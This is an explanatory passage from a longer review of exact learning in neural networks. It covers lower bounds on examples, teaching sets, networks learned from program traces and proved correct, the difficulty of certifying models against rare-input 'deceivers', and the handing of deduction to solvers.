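| Make this small | L(θ) = the average of ℓ(x, y, θ) over examples from a distribution μ | L*(θ) = the largest value, over all well-formed inputs x, of the average of ℓ(x, y, θ) over the acceptable answers y to x |
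| With a loss of 0 or 1 and one right answer per input | The fraction of inputs from μ that the model gets wrong | 0 if the model is right on every input, otherwise 1 |

A rare input hardly affects the average loss but counts in full toward the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss also equals the highest average loss the model could have under any distribution of inputs, because a distribution can put all its weight on the worst input. Exact learning therefore means generalizing to every possible distribution. Doing well on a few chosen distributions is not enough. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT learned two distributions of SimpleLogic problems but failed on a third.

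György and colleagues think many developers already want exactness without calling it that. When a new benchmark exposes a weakness, developers add training data, retrain the model and look for the next weakness. This would make little sense if they cared only about inputs like those in the original training data. They don't know what users will ask, so in effect they are trying to cover every distribution.

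The term "exact learning" comes from work by the computer scientist Dana Angluin, whose *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) studied learners that identify an unknown concept by asking questions about it. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular case belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, it proposes a definition and either learns that the definition is right or receives a counterexample. For example, a learner finding out who qualifies for home care might propose "everyone who is frail", and the teacher could reply with a frail person who lives with family and does not qualify. Angluin compared this with a criterion that Leslie Valiant had introduced a few years earlier, which machine learning theory mostly went on to follow. Under Valiant's criterion, the learner sees random examples and only has to be approximately right with high probability.

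### Telling "at least" from "greater than"

György and colleagues use a simple task to show how much the two goals can differ. The input is a pair of m-bit numbers, left and right, and the answer is yes or no. The correct rule could be "left is at least right" or "left is greater than right".

Both rules are linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives each input bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. Here the bits of the left number have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the bits of the right number have the negatives of those weights, so the total is the left number minus the right number. The threshold is 0 for "at least" and 1 for "greater than".

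Approximate learning is easy. According to a standard result, a linear classifier on d bits that fits n random examples from any distribution has an average error of at most d × ln(n/δ)/n, up to a constant factor, with probability at least 1 − δ. For two 32-bit numbers (d = 64), 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, this bound is about 1%, ignoring the constant.

Exact learning is much harder, because the two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. Of the 2ᵐ × 2ᵐ possible pairs of m-bit numbers, 2ᵐ are ties, so a random pair is a tie with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers.

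Theorem 3.2 in the paper turns this into a lower bound on the number of examples. Let ε be the smallest probability, over all pairs of candidate rules, that a random input gets different answers from the two rules. With fewer than 1/(2ε) random examples, every learner fails to identify at least one of the candidate rules with probability at least 1/4. A learner here is any method of getting from examples to a rule. For the comparison task, the proof goes as follows:

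1. The chance that n random examples contain no tie is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nε. If n is less than 1/(2ε), this is more than 1/2.
2. Without a tie, both rules give every example the same answer. The learner sees the same data whichever rule is correct, so it returns the same result, which is wrong for at least one of the rules.
3. The learner's chances of failing on the two rules therefore add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

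| Bits per number | Chance of a tie | The bound applies below |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 128 examples |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 32,768 examples |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion examples |
| 64 | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ examples |

With far fewer examples, the chance of failure is higher than 1/4. Only about one in 4,300 samples of a million random pairs of 32-bit numbers includes a tie, so a learner can do little better than guess between the two rules.

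Failures like this occur because the training data contains too few of the inputs that matter. People often blame them on data that leaves out part of the input space, but random pairs can include every possible input, and about half of the answers are yes.

If future inputs were random too, choosing the wrong rule would cause one mistake in 4.3 billion, a negligible error rate. But in real use, ties can be common. Suppose people get a free alarm button if they are at least 75. A model that has learned "greater than" instead of "at least" will wrongly reject everyone who is exactly 75.

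In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained the Neural GPU, an early network for learning arithmetic, to add. It got more than 99% of random sums right, even when the numbers were much longer than those in training, but it often failed when it had to carry a digit across many places. In binary, the chance that a random sum carries a digit k places is 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests almost never include a carry of more than about 20 places, which is about the length at which the models typically began to fail.

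### Learners that treat both rules alike

Theorem 3.2 guarantees failure on only one of the two rules, so a program that ignores the data and always returns "at least" succeeds whenever that is the correct rule. Developers need only one learner that succeeds at one task, so a theorem about the worst of several tasks may seem irrelevant.

Theorem 3.3 closes the loophole for symmetric learners. A learner is symmetric under a change to the data if making that change before training has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the trained model afterwards. A simple feedforward network that starts from random weights is symmetric under reordering of its inputs, because its starting weights come from the same distribution for every input and gradient descent treats every input the same way. If we reorder the bits the same way in every example, we can expect the same network with its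 inputs rearranged. The network is also symmetric under exchanging "yes" and "no" if the starting weights in its last layer are as likely to be positive as negative.

Now take examples labelled by "left is at least right", swap the two numbers in each, and then exchange yes and no:

| Original pair | At least? | Pair after swapping | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | Yes | 3, 5 | No |
| 3, 5 | No | 5, 3 | Yes |
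| 4, 4 | Yes | 4, 4 | No |

The new labels are exactly those of "left is greater than right". Random pairs are still random after swapping, so a symmetric learner is equally likely to fail on either rule. By Theorem 3.2, the probability of failure is at least 1/4 for one of the rules, so it is at least 1/4 for each. A network of this kind that trains on fewer than 2.1 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers therefore has a probability of 1/4 or more of failing to learn "at least".

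A transformer keeps track of the order of its inputs, so we can't use the swap. But before training it treats no symbol as special, so we can exchange 0s and 1s instead. This makes the larger of two numbers the smaller. For example, 101 and 011 (5 and 3) become 010 and 100 (2 and 4). If we also exchange yes and no, "at least" again becomes "greater than", and the same bound applies to a transformer that learns this task from scratch.

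György and colleagues see this as a mathematical version of an old argument. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn claimed that general-purpose networks that learn from experience would never generalize systematically, the way someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The theorem is broader than their claim because it covers every symmetric learner, not just neural networks. But its conclusion is weaker, because it shows that general learners need more examples and doesn't rule out their success.

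### Why gradient descent may still not get there

Even with the right examples, gradient descent can take a very long time to reach an exact solution. Developers usually train networks with cross-entropy loss, which rewards confidence in the right answer. For a linear classifier that can fit all the data, this training approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Once every example is on the correct side, the corrections shrink as confidence grows, so progress keeps slowing.

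György and colleagues simulated this for the comparison task, using a small set of examples for which the maximum-margin classifier is exactly right. Training reached an exact solution, but so slowly that they plotted the training time on an exponential scale. Larger steps might help, but the researchers leave open whether this would work for language models.

With less carefully chosen data, training can also converge to the wrong boundary. Suppose a classifier uses only the difference left minus right, and the closest "yes" example has a difference of 5 while the closest "no" example has a difference of −1. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between them, at 2, so the classifier will answer "no" to ties. In a second simulation, György and colleagues drew examples at random from the pairs nearest the true boundary, which are the most informative. The number of examples the maximum-margin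 classifier needed to become exact still grew exponentially with m.

This may explain Van den Broeck's report that training made a network unlearn forward chaining. An objective that favours a wide margin can move the weights away from a solution that is already perfect. Training on the number of mistakes would not do this, since a perfect network makes none. But gradient descent can't easily use that number, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it the same, so there is no slope to follow.

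### Choosing the examples

The lower bounds assume that the examples are random, so one remedy is to choose them. György and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin method can learn any linear classifier on d bits exactly from at most 2d + 2 suitably chosen examples. For two 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples instead of billions. In the proof, d + 1 pairs, each with a "yes" example and a "no" example close to the boundary, are enough to fix the boundary's position.

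For one-bit numbers, three examples are enough to teach "at least": the two ties, 0 and 0 (yes) and 1 and 1 (yes), plus 0 and 1 (no).

Such a set of examples is called a teaching set, and it works only for a particular learner. György and colleagues expect that a multilayer network trained on the same 130 examples would do very poorly. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest one may be infeasible. A language model has to learn language at the same time, so a teacher controls only part of what it reads.

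Teaching theory usually assumes that learners make no mistakes in working out which rules an example excludes. But a learner that wrongly excludes the correct rule early on may never return to it. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) allows for such mistakes and calculates how likely a given set of examples is to teach the correct rule anyway.

Counterexamples are a second remedy. If a learner proposes "greater than" when the correct rule is "at least", a teacher can reply with a tie, which is enough to correct a learner choosing between these two rules. But Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no efficient method can identify every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, from counterexamples alone. Learners that can also ask membership queries do much better. *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies*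 (2021) describes how researchers have used Angluin's method, with both counterexamples and membership queries, to find inputs that a trained network gets wrong. For large models, György and colleagues suggest borrowing from adversarial testing, in which a program searches for inputs that make a model fail.

A third remedy is to make the learner less symmetric by building in some knowledge of the task. Reordering the rules of a deduction problem or renaming its letters does not change the answer, and a designer can build a network whose output does not change either. The network then has fewer possibilities to consider. But this knowledge would not help it choose between "at least" and "greater than", and a system that reads ordinary language has to remain flexible. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that such structure is limited to what the designer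 already knew. Building rotational symmetry into a network, for example, does not give it any other law of physics.

Finally, developers can change the task, for example by training on written steps, as György and colleagues did with SimpleLogic, or by training a separate model to reject incorrect solutions.

### Whether the bounds apply to curated data and traces

Both theorems assume random examples labelled only with an answer, so strictly speaking they don't apply to language models, whose developers select their data. When a learner is choosing between two known rules, a single example of a tie is enough to tell them apart. György and colleagues accept this and recommend teaching sets for that reason. The theorems show that a common way of collecting data is bad for exact learning, but they leave open what a better way could achieve.

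Adding a few hard examples may not be enough for a flexible network, though. It could learn that 4 and 4 gives "yes" without learning the same for the other 4.3 billion ties. When Price and colleagues added sums with long carries to the Neural GPU's 20-digit training data, the models usually handled carries of 20 places but still failed at 30. The random starting point also mattered a lot. Of 1,121 models trained on decimal addition, 94% began to fail at carries of 7 to 9 places, while the best one managed 112.

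Traces can also help by turning a rare input into a sequence of common steps. Suppose a model compares two numbers bit by bit from the left and writes down each result. Random 32-bit examples will cover every step except what to answer when no bits are left, because two random 32-bit numbers almost never match in every bit. But half of all pairs of one-bit numbers are ties, as are a quarter of all pairs of two-bit numbers. If the training data includes short numbers, the model will see this last step many times, and the step is the same for numbers of any length.

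There is also a theoretical reason to prefer traces to answers. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which shows that no method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, even if the learner picks the inputs. Traces, which record what a program reads, writes and does at each step, are enough in principle. The theorem suggests that answers are a poor source of information about procedures, but it does not rule out learning deduction from them, because deduction is one function and the theorem concerns methods that must work for all computable functions.

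A finite amount of data can be enough to determine a transformer's output on every input. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree on all longer inputs too. However, the number of such inputs is enormous unless that length is very short.

The symmetry argument is also weaker for a large language model than for a network with no prior training. Ordinary text is not symmetric, and a model trained on a lot of it has already learned that 1 is greater than 0 and that "at least" includes equality. It therefore doesn't treat the two rules alike, and a prompt can state which one to use. The model must still apply the rule without slips, but the theorems do little to address that. For large language models, they illustrate how average performance can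 mislead, but they don't prove that such models must fail.

### Whether anyone needs correctness on every input

The worst-case loss cannot be used to measure progress, because a model that is wrong on one input in a billion gets the same score as a model that is always wrong. György and colleagues propose exactness mainly as a goal to guide the design of learning methods.

Exact learning also needs some limits as a goal. There is probably a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, so exact learning of deduction would require written steps or a maximum problem size. It would also require a definition of which inputs are well-formed. György and colleagues acknowledge that problems in ordinary language are rarely fully specified, but they don't consider this a fundamental obstacle.

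György and colleagues argue that a system with no mistakes spares its designers from deciding which mistakes are acceptable, and that even very unlikely mistakes become unacceptable when a system is powerful enough to make them catastrophic. They are replying to the practical objection that a mistake does no harm if it occurs only on inputs that nobody will ever type. Rare mistakes also add up. A service that answers a billion questions a day and is wrong once in a million will give 1,000 wrong answers a day. People can also look for mistakes to exploit. Someone who discovers that a payment system mishandles ties can send it only ties, and its accuracy on random inputs then offers no protection.

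These are good reasons to worry about more than average performance, but they support the weaker goal of soundness equally well. A sound system doesn't have to answer every question. If it said "I don't know" wherever it would otherwise have made a mistake, it would avoid most of the harm. In the exact learning framework, "I don't know" counts as a failure just like a wrong answer, unless it is the correct response.

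Rocha and colleagues propose a rival criterion, exactness at inference. A model meets it if the computation that produces its answer has the same structure as the process that generated the data, however the model acquired that computation. They argue that only a model that has settled on an exact rule can identify which questions its data answers. In their experiment, the rule was sin(x² + y²), the training points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test points lay up to 4 units away. A program that searches through formulas found the exact rule. Given that rule, the training data determined the answers for 56.3% of the distant test points, because sines repeat. Six neural networks were about as wrong on those points as on the other distant points. The networks disagreed with one another by less than a quarter of their actual error, so their agreement made them look more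 accurate than they were.

The experiment favours the formula search because its list of building blocks included the sine function. When the researchers removed sine, the program returned a wrong formula, although the poor fit showed that it was wrong. Rocha and colleagues also admit that a system that abstains whenever a premise is missing will sometimes abstain when a guess would have been right, and that it gets no credit for abstaining on a benchmark that forces a choice.

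### Whether scaling could get there anyway

György and colleagues consider the possibility that no change of direction is needed. If developers keep finding failures and adding data to fix them, they may end up with a teaching set without having planned one. Or the remaining mistakes may become so rare that models are logically coherent for all practical purposes. They reply that developers would make faster progress if they knew the real goal, and that even rare mistakes may be unacceptable where safety is at stake.

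Some of the evidence György and colleagues gave is now out of date. In 2025 they cited GPT-4's 0.6% success rate on travel planning and models that failed at counting. A few months later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) noted that DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the letters in a word by writing out its steps. Since then, models have nearly solved ZebraLogic and QMFOL's benchmark, and they have proved research-level theorems. But György and colleagues also predicted that people would keep discovering new failures of the same kind, and ProLong fits that prediction well.

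However, the way models fail has changed. On one ProofGrid task, only Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored above 80% with the lenient checker. With the strict checker, Gemini scored 44%, GPT-5.2 scored 12% and nearly every other model scored close to zero. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the strongest models mostly fail through procedural slips and no longer through crude errors of reasoning or planning. Better training can make slips rarer and longer proofs feasible, which would be enough for many uses even if the models never became exact.

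Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, argue that scaling reaches a limit short of symbolic reasoning. Rocha and colleagues make the related claim that enlarging a model expands its approximate part but leaves its exact part as its designers made it. By contrast, *The New Associationism* (2026) holds that deep learning's successes vindicate the statistical approach to learning.

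The evidence does not show that neural networks cannot learn exactly. Maltoni and Ferrara's small transformer learned a search-and-copy procedure that was not built into it, although it was trained on traces from a program. György and colleagues themselves hold that networks can learn exactly with suitable methods. But general success at language, images or even mathematics is weak evidence of exactness, because a network can do well overall and still make errors on rare inputs.

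Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, criticise statistical learning from a different angle. Its guarantees depend on an assumption about how the data arises, usually that the examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, which no finite set of observations can establish. In their view, a machine has learned a probability only if it can also derive from its records, without such an assumption, that its estimates will converge on the true value. This is stricter than exact learning in one respect, because being right is not enough. They also observe that AI systems for mathematics and programming now often combine a statistical part that proposes solutions with a deductive part that checks them. The statistical part can then make mistakes without making the whole system unsound. György and colleagues agree, but they add that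 the checker needs formal input, so a learned translator from ordinary language would still have to be right every time.

Better scores alone can't show that scaling has succeeded. A network that had learned "greater than" instead of "at least" would have about a 99.98% chance of making no mistakes on a million random pairs of 32-bit numbers. Testing every pair would take 2⁶⁴ trials.

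## Procedures learned exactly, and the difficulty of certifying them

Tests can miss rare failures, so a claim of exactness needs a proof. Researchers now have such proofs for a few small procedures, mostly in arithmetic. The strongest result is from Papazov and colleagues, who trained small networks on recordings of a hand-written program running, converted the networks into simple machines, and proved the machines correct on inputs of every length.

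### Why answers alone may not be enough

They used recordings partly because Gold's 1967 theorem shows that no learner can learn every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. Gold imagined a learner that receives inputs one at a time, each with its correct output, in a sequence that eventually includes every input. After each example, the learner names a program. It succeeds if it settles on a correct program after finitely many wrong guesses, even if it can't determine that it has succeeded.

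Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, describe Gold's proof as a construction that forces any given learner to keep changing its guess forever. One version uses functions that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number:

1. Show the learner outputs of 0 until its current program predicts 0 for the next input. This must happen eventually, because the function might be 0 from here on, and the learner is supposed to be able to learn that function too.
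2. Make the next output 1, so that the learner's program is wrong.
3. Go back to step 1.

The resulting function is computable, because a program can produce it by simulating the learner. But the learner names a wrong program infinitely often, so it never settles on a correct one. (Some of the learner's programs may never give an answer, so the construction has to run many of them side by side and use the first one that predicts 0.)

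Papazov and Flammarion also prove that answers alone are enough to learn a narrower class, the functions in P, which include deduction with definite clauses. The learner tries all programs in order of size and picks the first that gives the right outputs within a time limit. Without the limit, it could not distinguish a slow program from one that never finishes. But the number of programs grows faster than exponentially with their size, so this search is impractical.

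Recordings of a program's steps remove Gold's barrier for every computable function. Papazov and Flammarion compare the learner to a student who watches a teacher write on a blackboard but cannot see what the teacher is thinking. They also prove that no method can guarantee success from an amount of data that one could calculate in advance from the teacher's program.

### Learning from recordings on a grid

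Papazov and colleagues represented the blackboard as an unbounded grid of cells, each blank or containing a symbol. At every step, an agent reads the cell it is on, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stops. The agent has a fixed number of internal states, so it has to use the grid to store anything those states can't hold. The researchers wrote an expert agent by hand for each task. The one for binary addition has 11 states.

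This is part of the expert's 26-step run on 1 + 1. The expert has put a second plus sign in the row below the sum to mark the column it is working on.

| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves | Internal state (not recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | blank | down | Ready to pick up a digit |
| 10 | blank | blank | left | Carrying a 1 |
| 11 | blank | blank | left | Carrying a 1 |
| 12 | + | + | up | Carrying a 1 |
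| 13 | 1 | 0 | left | Carrying a 1 |
| 14 | blank | 1 | down | Finishing the carry |

For 1 + 0, the expert reads a 0 at step 9, and the next three steps look the same as they do here. At step 13, it leaves the 1 unchanged and moves down. The recording doesn't show any memory, so the network has to learn on its own to store the digit from step 9.

The network keeps a short list of numbers, h, as its memory. For each symbol x it can read, it has three tables of weights, A, B and C. It multiplies h by B to score each symbol it could write and by C to score each move, then picks the symbol and move with the highest scores. It multiplies h by A to get the memory for the next step. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores match the expert's recorded actions.

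| Task | Recordings | Longest numbers in training | Weights | Longest numbers in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |

The best networks passed at the longest lengths the researchers tested. To pass, a network had to match all of the expert's actions on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 1s takes 50,070,010 steps. If errors were independent, a network could make only about one error per 72 million steps to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. Such accuracy is possible because longer numbers require more steps but no new kinds of step.

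Many training runs were less successful. Of the nine networks trained for each task, each on a different schedule, five reached the cap for binary addition and only two did for decimal multiplication. All nine binary addition networks added the random 5,000-digit pairs correctly, but four failed on the repeated digits. As with the Neural GPU and its long carries, random tests did not reveal a systematic weakness.

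In the most ambitious experiment, a network learned to run other programs. The grid contained a Turing machine's rules, written as a table, and an input for the machine. The network had to look up the right rule, apply it, and repeat. It had 4,335 weights and trained on 75 recordings, which covered five machines and inputs of at most five symbols. In tests on 500-symbol inputs, it ran ten kinds of machine without a mistake. Five were not in its training data, including one that reverses its input and one that copies it. The longest run took over 15 million steps.

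### From a trained network to a proof

Even 50 million correct steps don't prove that a network is exact. Papazov and colleagues built an incorrect binary addition machine with 14 states, only three more than the expert. It matches the expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. More training data with numbers of up to three digits could therefore never rule it out.

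Testing up to a much greater length doesn't solve the problem in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two grid agents and calculate an input length that guarantees they will always behave identically if they do so up to that length. Suppose both agents simulate a program for as many steps as the input has symbols, and take different final actions only if the program has stopped by then. They behave identically on every input exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that calculated a safe test length could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

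A proof has to use the structure of the particular agent, which is difficult for the trained networks because their memory consists of 32-bit numbers. The binary addition network has 11 of these numbers, and so about 10¹⁰⁶ possible memory states. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a much smaller machine from each network, in one of two ways.

The first method runs the network on sample inputs and groups memories that are close together into single states. If two memories in a group lead to different actions on the same symbol, the method starts again with a stricter definition of "close". For binary addition, this gave a machine with 22 states. The second method uses a version of the network whose weights are probabilities. Extra training pushes each set of probabilities towards certainty about one choice, and the method then takes the most likely option from each set. This gave a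 machine with 17 states. Neither method uses the expert's internal states, and neither machine is a copy of the expert.

The proofs match each state of the extracted machine with a stage of the expert's work, such as carrying a 1 to the left. The 22-state machine has 50 combinations of stage, state and symbol to check. In each one, the machine must write and move as the expert does, and end in a state that matches the expert's next stage. The rest of the argument shows that no other combination can occur, however long the numbers are. For example, after the expert has processed k digits of the second number, the row above the marker always contains the first number plus those k digits. The machine and the expert start out matched and each step keeps them matched, so they agree at every step.

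There are eight such proofs, covering both kinds of addition, both kinds of multiplication, and the universal machine, which runs other machines. GPT-6 Astra wrote them, and the researchers checked the arguments and used a program to check the finite tables. One consequence is that the extracted universal machine correctly runs every binary Turing machine on every non-empty input.

These proofs are about the extracted machines. To transfer them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need assumptions that they support with experiments but don't prove:

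- For the grouping method, no further run of the network on any input may change the extracted machine. The binary addition machine stopped changing by the fourth of 100 sample runs, which is reassuring. The decimal multiplication machine was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 runs.
- For the probability method, the network's memory must stay close to a single state throughout every run. The distance has to be smaller than the gap between the score of the right action and that of its nearest rival, with some allowance for rounding.

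The second assumption is stronger than it may look. After the extra training, each choice in the arithmetic networks was certain to within about one part in ten million. But errors of that size would outweigh the right answer if they accumulated over 50 million steps. The proof requires that they never accumulate, which nobody has shown.

Someone who only wants correct sums can avoid the issue by running the extracted machine instead of the network. Training is then a way to find a program. But the researchers first had to write a correct program to make the recordings, much as György and colleagues needed a forward-chaining program to produce their training traces.

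### Learning arithmetic one column at a time

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove a result about the networks themselves, under different assumptions. They break an algorithm into small instructions, each concerning only a few bits. One instruction for addition might specify what to do when both digits in a column are 1. The network trains on each instruction separately, with the rest of the input left empty. To add two numbers, it applies all the matching instructions at once, rounds its outputs to 0 or 1, and repeats this on the result.

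For two 10-bit numbers, 40 training examples are enough, although there are about a million possible pairs. The researchers encode the examples so that none of them resembles another. The average output for a bit that should be 1 is then

w₁ + c × w₀

where w₁ is the positive contribution of the instruction that matches, w₀ is a small negative contribution, and c is the number of instructions that would also set this bit but don't match the input. The output has the right sign as long as c is less than w₁ divided by the size of w₀. For addition, that ratio is at least 4 and c is at most 1. Rounding stops small errors from building up, much as the hand-made BERT weights did for forward chaining.

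A single network's output varies around this average, so the proof averages the outputs of many networks. With enough networks, the result is correct on every input with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The same proof covers multiplication and an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", from which one can build any program.

The assumptions are demanding. The networks have two layers of unlimited width, and someone must supply the instructions, so the training data practically spells out the algorithm. A network trained to add 10-bit numbers cannot add 11-bit numbers without retraining. Back de Luca and colleagues trained real networks only to rearrange bits. Papazov and colleagues note that a similar test on arithmetic was impractical because it required too many networks.

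### Certificates and deceivers

Most networks come with no such proof, and people judge them by their answers to test questions. A certificate is a set of labelled examples that only the correct function, among those considered, can fit. Its size depends heavily on which other functions are considered. If the only candidates are "at least" and "greater than", a single tie, where both inputs are equal, is a certificate for "at least". Suppose the candidates also include, for each 32-bit number, a function that matches "at least" except that it wrongly answers "no" when both inputs equal that number. Each of these functions fails on only one tie, so the certificate has to include all 4.3 billion ties.

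Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove that very little spare capacity is enough to create candidates like these. They take any function that a circuit of threshold gates can compute and choose t of its n input bits. Inputs with the same values on those t bits form a block, which gives 2ᵗ blocks. For every block there is a deceiver, a function that gives a wrong answer somewhere in the block but agrees with the correct function everywhere else.

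A deceiver needs only one more gate than the original circuit. The new gate checks whether the t chosen bits match the block's pattern. If they do, it sends the output gate a signal strong enough to outweigh all its other inputs. Otherwise it has no effect.

Each test example belongs to exactly one block, so it can expose at most one deceiver. A certificate therefore needs at least 2ᵗ examples. Since t can be as large as n, ruling out every circuit with one extra gate can mean testing every input. In a transformer, one additional attention head in the last layer and six extra numbers per word have the same effect as the extra gate.

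This holds for every function the original circuit or transformer could compute, including some that were easy to certify before. Developers rarely know the smallest network that could do a task and usually train a much larger one, so the network is nearly always large enough to allow deceivers.

Accepting a fixed error rate makes certification much easier, because the number of examples needed then grows only moderately with n. But a rule on 64 input bits with a 1% error rate can be wrong on 184 quadrillion inputs. Limiting the number of mistakes to a fixed power of n still requires an exponentially large certificate.

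These bounds show that deceivers exist but leave open whether training produces them. To test this, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. They trained 150 models for each of three lengths and gave them the carries and other intermediate results during training. Every model also had to pass two checks without a mistake, each with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For each pair, the checks included the correct sum and every version of it with one bit changed. The researchers then tested the models on held-out pairs.

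| Bits per number | Models with mistakes, out of 150 | Median mistakes among those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 | 15.5 |

The mistakes hardly overlapped. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same test input, so it takes ten inputs to expose them all. But a random sample would need 3,010,601 inputs, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten models. Concentrating on sums with errors in the highest bits helped, but it still took a large share of those inputs, and at 12 bits one faulty model made no mistakes on them.

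So ordinary training does produce models that behave like deceivers. They are also extremely accurate, with five mistakes in a test set of over three million inputs. Because the ten models at 10 bits fail on different inputs, a majority vote among any three of them would have been right on the entire test set. Voting would make the system more reliable but would not certify it, since the models may share mistakes on inputs that the test did not include.

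Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest several ways past the bound. A trusted verifier could supply counterexamples, or training might tend to avoid most deceivers. Papazov and colleagues have some evidence for the second idea. They trained larger versions of their probability networks, which had enough capacity to behave like the 14-state machine that stops early, but five out of six still reached the 5,000-digit cap. Access to a model's intermediate computations could also help, because the bound applies only to tests of inputs and outputs, and a circuit diagram would show the gate that checks for one special pattern.

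### Reading the program instead of testing it

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, examined the inner workings of Transformer Programs, which are transformers with parts restricted so that researchers can read them. Each attention head must end up following a definite rule about which positions to use, and other components work like lookup tables. After training, software converts the whole model into Python code.

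One task was to replace every symbol in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. A trained program got every sequence in its test sample right. But a solver searched for inputs where the program's output violates the task's definition, and found that for seven copies of the symbol 4, the program output 6 at each position instead of 7.

The program counted all seven copies correctly but gave the wrong answer because its list of possible answers ran only from 1 to 6. That list came from the training data, in which no sequence had the same symbol seven times. Only one in 55,987 permitted inputs has seven copies of one symbol, so random testing could easily miss the problem, but anyone who reads the list in the code can spot it.

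Lee and colleagues then added training examples with six or seven copies of a symbol and retrained the model five times. They tested the five new models on all 335,922 permitted inputs, and every answer was right. Testing every input was feasible because there were only six symbols and sequences were at most seven symbols long. Reading the code had explained the earlier failure but did not provide this guarantee of correctness.

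The programs quickly become difficult to inspect. For a task that ranks symbols by how often they occur, they had more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual wrong answers but not the whole method. On a slightly different counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check sequences of total length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours. Converting a model into a readable program can also reduce its accuracy. One addition model was right 90.5% of the time while it could still blend several options, but the program extracted from it at that point was right only 14.2% of the time.

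Papazov and colleagues had a similar problem. Their probability networks were easier to convert into machines than their other networks, but could not fit even very small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

### The distance from deduction in ordinary language

None of these papers covers deduction, but the grid method seems able to handle forward chaining on formal rules, since the universal machine already does similar work when it looks up the rules of a Turing machine. An expert agent could do forward chaining on the grid, a network could learn from recordings of the agent, and a proof could show that the extracted machine is sound and complete for problems of every size.

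The extracted universal machine could also perform deduction without further training. Someone could write forward chaining as a Turing machine and put it on the grid with encoded facts and rules, and the universal machine would then carry out the deduction without error. But a person would have written the deductive procedure, and the network would have learned only how to run programs.

Reasoning in ordinary language is much further from being learned exactly or certified. The grid agents use between 4 and 12 symbols, while a language model handles tens of thousands of word pieces in more combinations than anyone can list. More importantly, every proof and exhaustive check described here starts from a definition of the right output for every input. Addition and deduction from definite clauses both have such a definition. Nobody has one for deciding what "Every Swede has a king" implies,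 or whether a house counts as a building, so there is no expert program to record and no precise statement to prove.

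## Handing the inference to solvers and proof checkers

A network doesn't need to learn forward chaining if a hand-written program can do it. The network can translate a problem from ordinary language into formal statements and pass them to a solver, which derives the answer. Or it can write a proof and pass it to a proof checker, which accepts or rejects it. In both cases, the inference is as reliable as the hand-written program, and the remaining risk is that the network gives the program the wrong input.

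### Translating a problem for a solver

Suppose a user writes: "Ann is frail and lives alone. Frail people who live alone qualify for home care. Anyone who qualifies for home care gets a free alarm button. Does Ann get one?" A language model translates this into Prolog:

```
frail(ann).
lives_alone(ann).
home_care(X) :- frail(X), lives_alone(X).
alarm_button(X) :- home_care(X).

?- alarm_button(ann).
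```

The Prolog interpreter starts from the last line and chains backward to the two facts about Ann, applying the rules without using the language model. It returns "true", and the system displays "yes" to the user.

Suppose the text contains the sentences "Only frail people qualify for home care" and "Ben is frail", and the user asks whether Ben qualifies. The first sentence means that anyone who qualifies is frail, so the correct translation is `frail(X) :- home_care(X)`, and the two sentences don't settle whether Ben qualifies. If the model writes `home_care(X) :- frail(X)` instead, the solver derives that he does. This answer is wrong even though the derivation is valid, and the solver can't catch the mistake because it receives only the translation.

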